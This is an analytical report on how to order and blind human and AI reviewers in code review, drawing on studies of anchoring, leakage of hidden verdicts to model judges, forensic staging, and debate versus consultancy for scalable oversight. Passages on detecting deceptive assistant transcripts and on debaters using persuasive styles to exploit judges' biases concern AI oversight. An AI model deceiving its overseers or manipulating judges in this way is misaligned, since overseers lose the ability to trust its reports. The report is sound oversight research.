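Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured how people's confidence in a first answer affects whether they revise it. They gave 27 students visual puzzles and looked at 206 cases in which a student's first answer differed from the AI's. Students who had rated their confidence at 1 out of 5 adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those who had rated it at 5.

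That drop isn't a bias in itself, because a reviewer who follows the earlier rule of switching only when their own confidence is below the model's accuracy would show the same pattern. It becomes a problem if people's confidence is unfounded. The students were right only 37% of the time before they saw the AI's answer, yet their average confidence was 3.66 out of 5. Cohen and colleagues ran this analysis after the fact on a small sample, and they caution that resisting advice helps in some cases and hurts in others.

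These two experiments don't show that recording an answer caused the underuse, because every participant recorded one. People also underuse advice when they haven't just recorded an answer. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The predictions improved the diagnoses of radiologists who were uncertain and worsened those of radiologists who were confident.

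In one part of the experiment, radiologists read each case unaided before seeing the AI's prediction, and the researchers found no sign that this order affected the quality of diagnoses. In other parts, radiologists often saw the prediction without having assessed the patient first. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image. The researchers calculate that most cases would be better left to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone than to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

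The study by Fogliato and colleagues is the most useful here because it has a comparison group. Deciding first lowered agreement with the AI's flags by 6 points, but radiologists who saw the flags from the start already rejected 29% of them. Requiring people to answer first seems to add to their existing reluctance to agree with the AI.

### Why the first verdict should stay on file

The team should keep each engineer's first verdict even if it acts on the final one, because only the first was made without the model's influence. With both in the log, the team can calculate how often engineers switch when the model turns out to be right and how often they switch when it turns out to be wrong, without running a separate trial. It can also see whether engineers' unaided judgement is getting worse over the months.

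Having the engineer judge before seeing the model's verdict also helps preserve doubt. In an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people chose not to answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%. An engineer who would have written "I can't tell whether this is safe" may therefore write "safe" after seeing the model's verdict. The form for the first verdict should include "can't tell" as an option, since a change the engineer couldn't assess is a good candidate for a closer look whatever the model's verdict.

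When an engineer changes a verdict from "bug" to "safe" after seeing the model's verdict, the engineer has either corrected a false alarm or dropped a real bug. A team can require a reason for such changes and ask a colleague to check some of them.

### How commit-then-reveal fails

People asked to answer first may give only a token answer. In the interface used by Fogliato and colleagues, every finding started at "0%" and "no", so a radiologist could leave most of the form untouched and click to see the AI's answers. The researchers were surprised that deciding first took no extra time (the median was 139 seconds per image, compared with 152 for the other group). Reading times varied enough that this could be chance, but radiologists may also have given some provisional answers quickly. Hussein Keke and colleagues let participants skip the first answer.

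Kovach and colleagues took more care, using a slider with no starting value and making the answers before and after the AI's recommendation equally likely to determine a participant's bonus. A team can copy both ideas by starting with a blank form and judging engineers on their first verdicts as well as their final ones. The team can also ask engineers which files they checked and where any bug is, which is hard to answer without having read the code.

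The engineer may see the model's verdict too early, because an automatic review is often on the pull request and in the engineer's email before anyone has opened the file. Hiding the verdict on one page doesn't help if a notification contains it, so the software has to hold back the model's comments, labels and notifications until the engineer has submitted their own verdict.

Reviewers who read the code first but see the model's verdict before committing to their own are only partly protected from anchoring. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) asked people to estimate quantities after reading background information and seeing an anchor. Their estimates covered 51% of the distance from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came before the information, and 68% when it came after. The comparison had no group without an anchor, so some of the remaining 32% shortfall may be ordinary error.

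The first answer may also reach the model. Suppose the engineer comments "safe" on the pull request, and the model starts its review a minute later with the comments in its input. The engineer judged independently, but that verdict could now anchor the model's. If the model agrees, the engineer will take it as confirmation and have even less reason to reconsider. The simplest safeguard is to run the model before the engineer starts and store its verdict with a timestamp. A team that wants the model to respond to the engineer's reasoning can run it again later and log that answer separately.

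### Blame for a missed diagnosis

The order of judgements can affect who gets blamed for an error, even when the error is the same. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study in *Nature Health* in which 282 people read about a fictional malpractice case. An AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, the radiologist found no bleeding, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then with it, and reached the same conclusion both times.

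The share of mock jurors who sided with the patient was 74.7% after the single read and 52.9% after the double read. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that the lower figure is close to what the researchers had found for cases without AI. Bernstein, who led the study, told AJMC that practices face a trade-off because reading twice takes longer.

The jurors judged only a case in which the AI was right and the radiologist disagreed with it twice. The study didn't test a case in which the radiologist found the bleeding alone and then changed the answer because the AI didn't detect it. A log could look much worse for that radiologist. A hospital shouldn't choose an arrangement based on one written scenario, but people who sign off on a model's work may reasonably want proof that they looked for themselves.

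### A rule for choosing

The team should first estimate what a missed serious bug would cost. In the table above, blind comparison takes about 25 more engineer-hours per 100 changes than showing the model's verdict beside the code. Suppose five of those changes contain a serious bug. In the example from the start of the report, an engineer who copies the model lets 10% of serious bugs through, while an independent pair lets 2% through. Blind comparison then catches 0.4 more bugs per 100 changes, which takes about 63 engineer-hours per extra bug caught. If a missed bug would cost more than those hours of work, as it easily might in code that handles payments, the team should use blind comparison. Blind comparison catches fewer extra bugs if the engineer and the model tend to miss the same ones.

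If blind comparison takes too many resources and one engineer has to make the decision, who should judge first depends on how much time the engineer has and how accurate they are relative to the model. Commit-then-reveal suits an engineer who is about as accurate as the model, or who has information the model lacks, such as how customers use the product. It requires enough time for a proper first review, because a rushed engineer is likely to give only a token verdict. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists relied more heavily on the AI's estimate when they were under time pressure.

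When time is short, or when the model is clearly more accurate and mistakes are easy to fix, the team should show the model's verdict beside the code and record the result as one review. Having the model judge first makes sense mainly for sorting a queue, so that engineers start with the changes most likely to contain bugs. In both cases, the team should still use blind comparison on a random sample of the changes marked "safe".

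## Deciding what the second reviewer may see

A model that reviews a code change searches the repository, picks out lines that seem important, reasons about them, attaches a label such as "safe" or "bug", and may add a confidence score. A team can show the engineer some of this work and withhold the rest. For example, the engineer might see the lines the model flagged as suspicious but not its conclusions about them.

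### Evidence without a label

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind separated a fact-checking model's output into parts in this way. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini had given to users. Trained raters had already determined whether each sentence was accurate. The fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotes as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a label. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common label. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that label.

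The model labelled 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Online workers without help were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the model was right only 60.5% of the time and the workers' majority vote 71.3%. Using the workers' answers for those sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This method, called routing by confidence, works only if people do better than the model on the cases they receive.

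The researchers then tested whether the model's output could help people on those 280 sentences, where the model was less accurate than people. They ran ten conditions with about 72 different people in each. One group had no help, eight saw various parts of the output, and one saw two outputs supporting opposite labels. The next section discusses that last condition. The table shows the accuracy of three groups.

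| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and labels | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.)

People who saw the AI's labels with its reasoning gained the most accuracy when the AI was right and lost the most when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, people who saw a label with a confidence score were also significantly less accurate than unaided people. People who saw only a label were less accurate too, but the difference just missed significance, so the experiment doesn't show that showing only a label is safe. Search results alone made little difference, which suggests that the model's selection of quotes was the useful part.

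People saw several on-screen warnings that the AI could mislead them. In a separate test, a bonus worth an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy did not reduce over-reliance on the display with reasoning and labels.

Evidence can help even when the label is wrong, because the model may have found the right web page and misread it. But the model's choice of quotes can also sway the reviewer. In DeepMind's system, the quotes came from a run that had reached the model's majority label, so they may have favored that label, and people could not see what the model had passed over. This matters little there, because the person's answer replaces the model's. But if a team counts the engineer's approval as a second check alongside the model's, that check isn't independent when the engineer has seen the model's chosen quotes, even if the label was hidden.

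The statistical support for showing evidence is also modest. The 6-point overall gain has a p-value of 0.023, but it was one of nine comparisons with the unaided group. If none of the displays had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be almost a one in five chance of at least one difference this large. Every kind of help also made people slower, and evidence slowed them more than some of the others did.

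### When reviewers get better at the task

To collect enough answers for a majority vote, Jain and colleagues ran another round with the evidence display, open to all previous participants. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Sending those sentences to people who were shown the evidence gave 91.3% accuracy on the full set, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

This figure probably overstates the benefit of evidence. The comparable result without help, 89.3%, came from the first round, when the workers were new to the task. In a later round with practised workers, routing reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence, so practice may explain much of the earlier gain. The researchers also chose the 0.62 threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which somewhat inflates all the routing results.

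By that later round, unaided workers' accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the low-confidence sentences, evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the fullest display, with reasoning, labels and confidence, lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. Perhaps the workers had learned to find good sources themselves, so the AI's search added little but its labels could still mislead them. An engineer who knows the codebase is probably more like the practised workers than the new ones. A team that tests a display on new staff should test it again a few months later.

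### What a confidence score adds

In a more encouraging experiment on confidence scores, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, asked 108 people questions about planning meals for diabetes. People answered each question alone, again after seeing an AI's suggestion, and a third time with one of six additional displays. Seeing the AI's confidence alongside their own made people more accurate.

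Everyone in that experiment had already seen the AI's answer, and many had followed it. When it was wrong, people abandoned 94 of their 203 correct first answers. A confidence score could give them a reason to return to those answers. The result is tentative because each display had only 18 people and no group answered a third time without new information. It suggests that a team already showing reviewers the AI's answer may gain by adding the model's confidence, but it doesn't support showing either to a reviewer who would otherwise see neither.

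A score can also change how the evidence looks. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, people compared a criminal's face with possible matches, each shown with a similarity score supposedly from a computer. The scores were assigned at random, yet people judged the faces with higher scores to look more like the criminal. An engineer who sees "92% likely to contain a bug" beside a few lines of code may likewise find those lines more suspicious than if the score weren't there.

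### Two answers or smaller questions

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested two other ways of helping people with questions on which a model was unsure. In the first, people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the second, the model divided the question into subtasks and answered them. People then answered the subtasks on which the model's confidence was below 0.8, and the model assembled the final answer. The questions covered web searches, long texts, expert science and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be behaving deceptively.

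The table gives accuracy on 122 questions from the model's least confident answers.

| Help | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

Xu and colleagues interpret the first method's results as over-reliance, because people's accuracy improved significantly only where the AI was right. But where the AI was wrong, people shown two answers were no less accurate than unaided people, so this was not over-reliance by Jain and colleagues' standard. The method's weakness is that it did little to help people catch the AI's errors. In some cases where people rejected a correct suggestion, it was often the second of the two, and they may have anchored on the first. A team that shows two answers should randomise their order.

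Subtasks raised individual accuracy from 32% to 49% on web searches and from 35% to 54% on long texts, but accuracy fell to zero on all three sets of deception transcripts. There, the model had written subtasks about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. A code review could fail in the same way if a model produced subtasks about test coverage and error handling but none about why the change sends customer data to an unfamiliar address. Choosing the questions is also a judgement, and a second reviewer who works from the first reviewer's list will leave out the same questions.

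The paper suggests that subtasks carried less risk of over-reliance because people did not see the model's answers, but it also describes a screen that showed the model's answer next to every subtask. The experiment therefore can't show what effect hiding those answers would have.

Routing by confidence hardly helped here, raising accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3% across 952 test questions. Unlike the workers in DeepMind's first rounds, people did worse than the AI even where it was least confident. On the deception transcripts, the model's confidence also didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was about 0.5, so routing by confidence would have picked cases for human review more or less at random.

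### Swapping the score shown to a model judge

When the second reviewer is a model, software controls every word it receives, so hiding a verdict from it should be easy. Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Makes the Decision?*, an audit of a process for detecting illicit Bitcoin transactions. A detector gives each transaction a risk score. A model called the investigator gathers evidence, another component retrieves the relevant regulations, and a model judge decides whether to flag the case. A fixed rule can also flag it without the judge.

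To find out whether the judge relied on the evidence or the risk score, the researchers gave it the same evidence twice, once with a score of 0.10 and once with 0.90. They called the difference between the two flagging rates the score effect. This effect is 0 points if the judge ignores the score and 100 if it follows the score completely. They used four open models and two prompts. The process's original prompt told the judge to match its verdict to a risk level derived from the score, while a neutral prompt described the score as an uncertain estimate.

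| Judge | Readable cases: original / neutral prompt | Real transactions: original / neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 / 48 | 100 / 57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 / 5 | 100 / 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86 / 9 | 100 / 13 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42 / 10 | 100 / 0 |

The readable cases stated the decisive facts in words and quoted the relevant regulations, while the real transactions had anonymous features that the judge could not interpret. Larger models and the neutral prompt helped a lot on the readable cases, but on the real transactions Llama 70B followed the score completely under both prompts. The zero for Qwen 14B doesn't show good judgement, because the model never flagged a transaction in that condition.

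Following the detector's score is sometimes reasonable. The score is informative, with an AUC of 0.87 for separating illicit transactions from legitimate ones, and a judge that can't read the evidence has little else to go on. In the original prompt, the judge was also more or less instructed to follow it. Following the score is harder to defend when readable evidence contradicts it, yet Llama 8B with the original prompt followed the wrong score in 96% of such calls, compared with 16% for Llama 70B.

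The audit also shows why genuine quotations are weak proof that a reviewer used the evidence. The researchers hid the score and replaced the regulations in the readable cases with ones that did not apply. Llama 8B still flagged 90% of the cases that involved a violation, and 50 of its 123 flags in this test quoted an inapplicable regulation as the basis. The citation check accepted every such quotation because it checked only that the words existed. A second reviewer who sees quotations needs to check that they are relevant to the question.

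### What a hidden score leaves behind

Leakage occurs when information about a hidden verdict reaches a reviewer by another route. Chaughule and colleagues looked for leakage by removing the score from the judge's prompt in 120 cases and leaving the investigator's evidence unchanged.

When Llama 8B could see the score, it flagged 86% of the legitimate transactions with high scores and none of those with low scores. Its distinctions had come from the score, and when the score was hidden, it flagged every case. Every legitimate case then went to a human reviewer, compared with 50% when the score was visible.

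Qwen 14B couldn't see the scores, but it still flagged 72% of the legitimate transactions with high scores and only 37% of those with low scores. This may be partly because the evidence still reflected the scores. The researchers described each body of evidence using features such as the number of wallets the investigator had looked up, the number of tool errors and whether it had reached its limit on steps. A statistical model using only these features could predict whether the score had been high or low with an AUC of 0.80, meaning that, given one case of each kind, it would rank the high-scoring one higher 80% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the high and low labels, the AUC fell to 0.49, about what chance would give.

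Chaughule and colleagues attribute this to the investigator, which had seen the score while gathering the evidence. If it digs deeper into cases that already look risky, the judge can infer suspicion from the length of an investigation. But high-scoring transactions may also involve more wallets, and so need more lookups even from an investigator that hasn't seen the score. The audit included no investigations done without the score, so it can't separate these explanations. It does show that the evidence still contained information about the score after the score was removed.

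Information also leaked more directly in 17 of 154 investigations, where one of the investigator's tools returned fields derived from the correct labels. These fields could reveal the answer, but rerunning those cases without them changed only one outcome.

The judges were small, old models by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model might use the evidence better, but it might also be better at inferring a hidden score from it.

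### Releasing information in stages

Sometimes a reviewer needs information that could bias them. A fingerprint examiner has to compare a suspect's print with the one from the crime scene, but seeing the suspect's print can affect which details the examiner finds in a smudged crime-scene print. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, proposed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner analyses the crime-scene print alone, records each finding with a confidence level, and only then sees the suspect's print.

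An earlier procedure, sequential unmasking, let examiners change anything afterwards as long as they documented it. Dror and colleagues object that documentation makes a biased change easier to spot but doesn't prevent it. They suggest limiting the number of changes, or letting examiners add findings but not delete them. Another option is to base the limits on the confidence the examiner recorded. Examiners could revise a tentative finding fairly freely, but the rules could forbid changes to a confident one or require blind review by a colleague.

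This is a stricter form of commit-then-reveal, and an expanded version applies it to everything an expert might see. The expanded version presents the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first. In the example from *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, a forensic pathologist examines the body before hearing anything else about the case. *Biased and Biasing* recommends that detectives watch camera footage before they read eyewitness statements. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) offers laboratories a worksheet for applying the expanded version.

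The evidence that forensic experts are open to bias is stronger than the evidence for this remedy. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review by Cooper and Meterko that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes a 2023 test in which firearms examiners wrongly matched bullets to a gun in almost 20% of the difficult comparisons. One examiner who made this error had asked a colleague to verify the result, and the colleague, who knew the first conclusion, agreed with it.

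Scurich and Albright know of only one study of verification in firearms work. In it, the odds that a second examiner disagreed with the first were five times higher when the second didn't know the first examiner's conclusion. If examiners who knew the conclusion disagreed in 2% of cases, for example, those who didn't would disagree in about 9%. The study used real casework in which nobody knew the right answers, so it can't show whether the additional disagreements caught errors. But it is good evidence that verification gives a misleading impression of agreement when the second examiner knows the first one's conclusion.

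Staging also has limits. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, participants decided the manner of death in cases with a single gunshot wound. Those who had first reached a conclusion from the autopsy changed it to fit the other information about the case, and the order of presentation made no difference. They may have been right to change, since a single gunshot wound often isn't enough to tell suicide from homicide. A staged procedure preserves the first verdict, but it won't keep strong later information from dominating the final one. The 2026 review *Decision-making at the crime scene* says it is unclear how investigators could apply the expanded procedure at a crime scene. Staging is easier in code review, because software can control what appears on the page.

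### Preparing a blind packet

A review packet is everything the second reviewer receives about an item. For a code change that a model has already reviewed, a team could prepare one as follows.

1. List everything that could reach the engineer, including comments, labels, notifications and the author's name. Keep what the engineer needs to judge the code and remove the rest.
2. Build the packet from the original code and tests. If a model gathers supporting evidence, run it in a new session without the first verdict, and give it the same number of searches for every change so that the amount of evidence reveals less.
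3. Ask an open question, such as "Does this change contain a serious bug?" Scurich and Albright criticise a US ballistics database whose reports tell examiners that a possible match "must be confirmed", which suggests the answer.
4. Include changes that the model marked "safe" as well as those it marked "bug". If engineers receive only suspected bugs, the request itself gives away the verdict.
5. Release the code and tests first, then the author's explanation, then any evidence the model selected. The model's reasoning, label and confidence come last, if at all. Record a verdict and a confidence level before each release that might change the engineer's mind.
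6. Have a colleague who hasn't seen the model's verdict check any change to a judgement that the engineer originally recorded with high confidence.

A packet for a model reviewer also has to fit in the model's input. In the audit, the server cut off long prompts when the limit was too low, and the judge then returned no verdict in 70% of cases.

### Testing the packet for leakage

The first test for leaks is to change the stored verdict from "safe" to "bug", rebuild the packet and compare the two versions. Any difference means the packet leaks the verdict. Chaughule and colleagues ran a similar check on the judge's blinded prompts and got identical replies in all 600 comparisons when they changed the score. The team should also search the packet for the verdict in any form, since a score of 0.9 may appear as "90%", "high risk" or part of a file name.

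This test misses leaks through the evidence if the preparer worked before the swap. Someone can look for those leaks by trying to guess hidden information from the packet, but that information has to be unrelated to the quality of the code. Correctly guessing the hidden verdict doesn't prove leakage, because an engineer who finds a glaring bug can guess that the model found it too.

The team can arrange this by preparing two packets for each of 100 changes. It tells the preparer that the first verdict was "safe" for one packet and "bug" for the other, using a new session each time if the preparer is a model. A guesser then sees both packets in random order and picks the one whose preparer was told "bug". The code is the same in both, so the guesser can't use its quality as a clue. Without leakage, the guesser should be right about 50 times, and more than 60 times in fewer than 2% of such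 tests.

If the guesser does better than that, the team should look for what revealed the verdict. Perhaps the preparer quoted more lines after hearing "bug", or described the same function in more alarming terms. Fixed limits on length and searches may remove some of these signs, but it is safest to use a preparer who doesn't know the verdict. The team can check whether that is enough by rerunning the mechanical test from the start and gathering the evidence afresh after each swap. Because a model preparer's output varies from run to run, the team should compare several packets from each version and look for consistent differences.

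## Judging opposing arguments

A reviewer who sees a model's argument can also be shown the argument against it. In a setup called consultancy, one model argues for one answer and a judge decides whether to accept it. For example, an engineer might read only a model's case that a code change is safe. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a method of scalable oversight, the engineer would also read a second copy of the model arguing that the change contains a bug. Debates usually run for several rounds, but the people in the DeepMind experiments who saw two outputs supporting opposite labels were, in effect, judging a one-round debate.

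A consultant argues for one answer, which acts as an anchor for the judge. A debate supplies two opposing anchors, and the second argument may point to evidence that a judge who had read only the first would never have looked for. But if both arguments are equally convincing, the judge is left near 50% confidence in each answer, less anchored but no better informed. Debate improves judgement only if the true side is easier to argue. An experiment therefore has to measure whether judges get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just whether they move less towards the model's answer.

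### An easy baseline and a hard one

Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. Their judges answered questions about a text that only the debaters could read, and they were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. When people played the consultant, many of the judges' errors occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). Khan and colleagues (2024) found a similar advantage with language models as debaters. According to Recchia and colleagues, Khan's team also found that judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weak models judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was not consistently better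 than having the judge answer directly.

In these comparisons, the researchers assigned the consultants' positions so that they argued for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always agrees with such a consultant is right 50% of the time, so more persuasive consultants predictably lowered accuracy. In practice, a model normally argues for the answer it would give anyway, so a judge who always agrees is as accurate as the model. Researchers call this arrangement open consultancy, and it is much harder for other methods to beat. Recchia and colleagues wrote in the 2026 AAAI version of their paper that they knew of no public test in which any method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant.

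### Reading both arguments first

The first experiment by Recchia and colleagues used this harder baseline. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants stated a probability for their answer, questioned GPT-3.5 about it, and stated a probability again. The researchers had already recorded the model's direct answers, which were right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time. Before questioning the model, a randomly chosen half also read two model-written arguments, one for each answer.

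| | Conversation only | Both arguments, then conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the model's answer (log-odds) | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| Final accuracy (model alone: 75%) | 69% | 73% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

The log-odds of a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 50% is 0 and 75% is about 1.1. Someone who started at 50% would end at 83% after moving 1.60, and at 74% after moving 1.07. Since the model was right three times in four, someone with no other information should have ended at 75%. By that standard, people who only talked to the model moved too far, while those who had read both arguments moved about the right distance. The standard is rough, because participants didn't know the 75% figure and the conversation gave them other evidence.

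People who read both arguments were also more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. People reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had originally got wrong, but 20 of those 72 successes are less impressive because the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation.

The arguments did not clearly help people tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. They made people move less towards the model's answer, but the effect was not significantly larger when the answer was wrong than when it was right. The four-point gain in overall accuracy was not significant either, and neither group was more accurate than the model alone.

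The Brier score measures how well stated probabilities match outcomes. It is the average squared difference between the probability given to an answer and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Giving an answer a 90% chance produces a squared error of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The scores in the table look like a common variant that adds the squared errors for both answers, so someone who always says 50% scores 0.5.

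The group that read both arguments was right about as often as the other group, but its confidence was a poorer guide to when it was right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the other group benefited from trusting a model that was usually right. This can't be the whole explanation, because someone who knows nothing else will score worse by being more than 75% sure of a source that is right 75% of the time.

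The AAAI version's short summary of this experiment gives the overall accuracies but leaves out the gain on the model's wrong answers and the worse Brier scores. Someone who reads only that version would therefore conclude that the arguments made no difference.

### Research that confirms the model's answer

The participants in the first experiment had no source to check the model against. In the second, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to research 48 questions each online, for about 20 minutes per question. Everyone first saw an answer written by GPT-4, whose answers were right 75% of the time. Half also got the model's list of points to investigate, but it did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with the list and 74% without it.

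People became more confident in the model's answer when they read it, and again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. One participant who became more confident in a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs.

Failing to find a contradiction is a good reason for confidence only if the search would probably have found one that existed. Here it often wouldn't have, since experts thought only 39% of the model's suggested points on questions it had got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. An engineer who spends 20 minutes failing to find a bug in unfamiliar code is in a similar position. Paying for accuracy doesn't seem to solve the problem, since confidence in wrong answers also rose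 among the later participants, who could earn a $15 bonus for a correct answer.

The preprint also describes ten people, omitted from the AAAI version, who did the research without AI assistance. They were right 73% of the time, as often as the people who had seen the model's answer, and two of them outscored all 106 others. This is weak evidence because the group was small and not randomly assigned. But if the result held in a larger trial, it would mean that showing people the model's answer made their verdicts less independent without making them more accurate.

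### How people beat the model in an earlier study

These results are less encouraging than those of Bowman and colleagues (2022), whose participants answered questions in conversation with a model and did better than either people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues thought that cross-examining the model had helped. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts, they found that on a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when people sent none. They suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise adopted the model's.

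In an invented example, a person knows the answer to 30% of the questions and accepts the model's answer to the rest. If the model is right 60% of the time on both kinds of question, the pair is right 72% of the time, 12 points more than the model alone, although nobody has examined an argument. If the model improves to 95%, the pair reaches 96.5%, and the person adds only 1.5 points. The strategy also catches none of the model's errors on questions the person can't answer, and those are the questions scalable oversight is meant for.

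The number of messages doesn't prove that people used this strategy. They probably sent more messages about harder questions, which they were more likely to get wrong anyway. The pattern also didn't appear on the study's other test, whose questions were about long stories that participants didn't have time to read in full. Prior knowledge wouldn't have helped there, so something else must explain why people did well.

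### Newer debate experiments

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report a more favourable result. Their experiments had 507 human judges and covered little-known facts about science and technology. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a consultant argued for an assigned statement instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

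The 16-point gain exaggerates the benefit, because the debate group happened to start below chance. Judges who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would also have improved, to 50%. The percentages imply that this group had 92 people, too few to distinguish 57.6% from a coin toss. But two other groups read debates of the same kind before discussing them, and their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54%. Together, the three groups went from about 48% to 59%, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Debate probably improves people's accuracy on questions they know little about by roughly ten points.

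The study doesn't show that debate is better than asking a model. Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers treated as a weaker judge, chose the true statement about 85% of the time before seeing any debate, and Gemini 3 Flash did so 93% of the time. Human judges who had adopted either model's answer would have been right far more often than those who read the debates.

Debate sometimes strengthened model judges' initial beliefs. The researchers instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief about the topic, such as that nobody has ever built a supersonic aircraft. These copies were right 13% of the time before a debate and 8% after it, whereas a consultancy raised their accuracy from 11% to 21%. A debate always contains an argument for what the judge already believes, which may be why it changed these judges' minds less. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, improved from 4%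 to 20% after a debate. The instructions told the models to answer from the assigned perspective, so these results may partly reflect obedience rather than a failure to weigh the arguments.

Debate has beaten open consultancy when all the participants were models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a weaker model judged whether a stronger model's solution to a programming or logic problem was correct. In open consultancy, the judge saw the solution and its author's defence of it. In debate, it also saw the arguments of a critic, which could agree or disagree. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than in open consultancy, and judges rejected correct solutions about as often.

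In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. The judges also did much less checking themselves when a critic was present, treating its opinion as testimony instead of a claim to test. This resembles automation bias in people. A team could look for it in its own model judge's reasoning.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, so a team reviewing code can probably skip the later rounds and spend the money on a better critic.

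### Persuasive style

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, a Brown University study, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how much persuasive writing can help a debater with a weak case. They built 68 debates from four short detective stories with known culprits. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used a style designed to exploit one of four biases: anchoring, a preference for longer answers, a preference for technical language, or a tendency to overlook faulty reasoning. The side using this style was sometimes accusing the culprit and sometimes the innocent suspect. The researchers then had 369 people judge one debate each.

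The styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the gap between how often people chose the first speaker when that speaker used a style (66.9%) and when the opponent did (49.7%). When neither side used one, people chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time. The styles therefore seem to have helped second speakers a good deal and first speakers not at all, although only 72 people judged the debates without them.

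The average effect of such styles is probably smaller than 8.6 points. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers tested each debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the side using the style and none changed the other way.

Anchoring alone had an effect of 9.2 points, which was not statistically significant (interval −2.4 to 20.4). None of the four styles had a significant effect on its own, since only about 75 people saw each one, and the four estimates were similar. The study is therefore inconclusive about anchoring in debate. It also tested an anchor that a debater creates from its own opening statement, and a judge who already knows another reviewer's verdict may respond differently.

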